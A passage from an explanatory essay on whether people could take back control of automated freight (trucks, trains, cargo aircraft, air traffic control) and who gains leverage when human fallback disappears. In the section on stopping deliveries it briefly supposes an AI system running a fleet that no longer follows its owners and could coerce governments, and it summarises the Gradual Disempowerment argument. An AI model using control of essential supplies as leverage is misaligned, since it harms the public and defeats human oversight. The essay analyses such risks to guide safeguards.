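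The reserve drivers would also have to reach the trucks, and some would be on the other side of the country. If the fault had damaged the brake controllers, a driver in the cab couldn't help. Switching back to manual driving therefore works best when the driving software is separate from the basic controls.

### Trains, aircraft and control rooms

People could take over American freight trains much more easily, because an engineer and usually a conductor are already on board. If energy-management software fails, the engineer works the throttle. If positive train control (PTC) fails across a whole railroad, trains are not allowed to set out on lines that require it, so the regulator would have to decide whether running trains more slowly without PTC was safer than running none.

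Dispatching could limit traffic even if every train worked. If a dispatcher needs four minutes to read out a movement authority, hear the crew repeat it and write it down, they can issue 15 an hour. If each train needs three authorities every two hours, one dispatcher can handle ten trains, with no time for anything else. A railroad that normally gives each dispatcher 30 trains would have to park two-thirds of them or find three times as many dispatchers.

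Replacing AutoHaul with drivers would take fewer people than its tonnage suggests. Rio Tinto runs a little over 30 loaded trains a day and the same number return empty, so it would need about 60 driver shifts a day if each trip took one shift. It still uses drivers near the ports, which keeps some people familiar with the trains. But they would need to know the whole route, and the company would have to get them to trains stopped in the desert.

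Cargo pilots have the strongest formal protection against losing practice. American airline pilots must normally make at least three take-offs and landings every 90 days, though a simulator counts. They can fly without the autopilot, but fewer aircraft can then use the same airspace. Between 29,000 and 41,000 feet, where aircraft fly only 1,000 feet apart vertically, each one normally needs equipment that holds its altitude automatically. Without it, a freighter usually has to fly lower, where it burns more fuel. On a long ocean crossing, it might have to carry less cargo or stop to refuel.

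Air traffic control loses the most capacity. Controllers who can't see aircraft on radar can still keep them apart using reported positions, times and paper strips, but they need much larger gaps. At 480 knots, a ten-minute gap is 80 nautical miles, compared with the usual radar minimum of 5. On one route at one altitude, 5-mile spacing would in theory allow 96 aircraft an hour, while ten-minute spacing would allow six. The real difference is smaller, because controllers couldn't manage 96 aircraft an hour and can use other altitudes. The estimate is still consistent with Britain's experience in 2023, when staff typing in flight plans by hand could process less than a tenth as many as the software.

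The computers that assign loads and track containers need a fallback too. Gieger and Metzger (2026) write in *How using autonomous AI in supply chains can build economic resilience* that most supply chains still rely on disconnected systems and people who pass information between them. They want AI agents to detect a disruption and reorganise deliveries in minutes, where this once took days. Metzger works for SAP, which sells business software, and the article offers little evidence on how well such agents perform. Faster responses would help in an ordinary disruption, but the agents would replace the clumsy handovers that kept Maersk working in 2017, when its staff knew enough about the business to run it by phone and on paper.

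### Who could threaten to stop deliveries?

If people can't take over again, whoever controls the automation has power over everyone who needs deliveries. A modern city needs food, fuel and medicine to arrive every few days. If automation removes the drivers and dispatchers who could make these deliveries without it, then after some years a long stoppage would do so much harm that a government might accept the controller's demands to avoid one. The government might also hesitate to switch off a system that was behaving badly. The controller could be a company, a foreign state that had gained access, or an AI system that operated the fleet and no longer followed its owners' instructions.

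Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a broader argument in *Gradual Disempowerment*, one that doesn't require anyone to make a threat. They argue that governments and companies serve people's interests partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. As AI replaces human labour, that dependence weakens, and institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Each step may look sensible, and anyone who refuses to take it loses ground to competitors. Their argument is about the economy and the state as a whole, but it also applies to freight. Truckers and train crews can strike or refuse an order they think is wrong, such as one to cut off supplies to a rebellious city. With driverless trucks, whoever directs the software makes that choice.

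Human control over freight isn't always benign either. The Canadian lockout was a decision by two companies that together carried nearly all the country's rail freight. Strikes have also cut off people who had no part in the dispute. So the comparison should cover the different holders of this power and how society can restrain each of them.

A company has less power to threaten a stoppage if rival suppliers can replace its trucks. Suppose there are *n* equal suppliers and each can run its trucks a fraction *s* more than usual. The others can cover the loss of one if (*n* − 1) × *s* is at least 1. With 20% spare capacity, that takes six suppliers. If there were only two, each would need 100% spare capacity, which no profitable company is likely to keep. Rivals also help only if they are independent of each other, but two brands may rent the same cloud computers or buy lidar from the same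 factory.

Governments can also use the law to prevent or end a stoppage. They can regulate prices, break up monopolies or take over a company in an emergency. Canada's government got its railways running again within days, and the US Congress imposed a labour agreement in December 2022 to prevent a national rail strike. Canada's order worked because the crews, locomotives and dispatchers were all still there. An order to restart a fleet would achieve much less if only one company's engineers understood the software, or if that company had lost control of it. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring suppliers to deposit working copies of their software and signing keys with a third party, though those copies would need protection from theft.

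Physical access to trucks makes it easier for people to stop a fleet from being misused than to make it deliver. A truck needs people to load it, refuel it and repair its tyres, and police can block its road. Someone who used a fleet for a purpose that terminal staff opposed would probably run out of fuel within a few days. But withholding fuel or labour puts little pressure on a controller who refuses to deliver, because a parked truck needs neither. In that case, access to the truck helps only if somebody can drive it.

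With 200 trucks, Aurora would have almost no leverage of this kind, and even 30,000 would give it less than a large strike gives a union today. The danger would grow if a few suppliers carried a large share of freight and the alternatives disappeared. Gradual disempowerment is a serious concern partly because this could happen without anyone deciding that it should. A carrier saves money as soon as it stops hiring drivers, but the lack of drivers to fall back on becomes visible only in an emergency. Regulators could watch for growing dependence by counting licensed drivers who have driven recently, testing how much freight those drivers can move without the software, and measuring how quickly customers can change suppliers.
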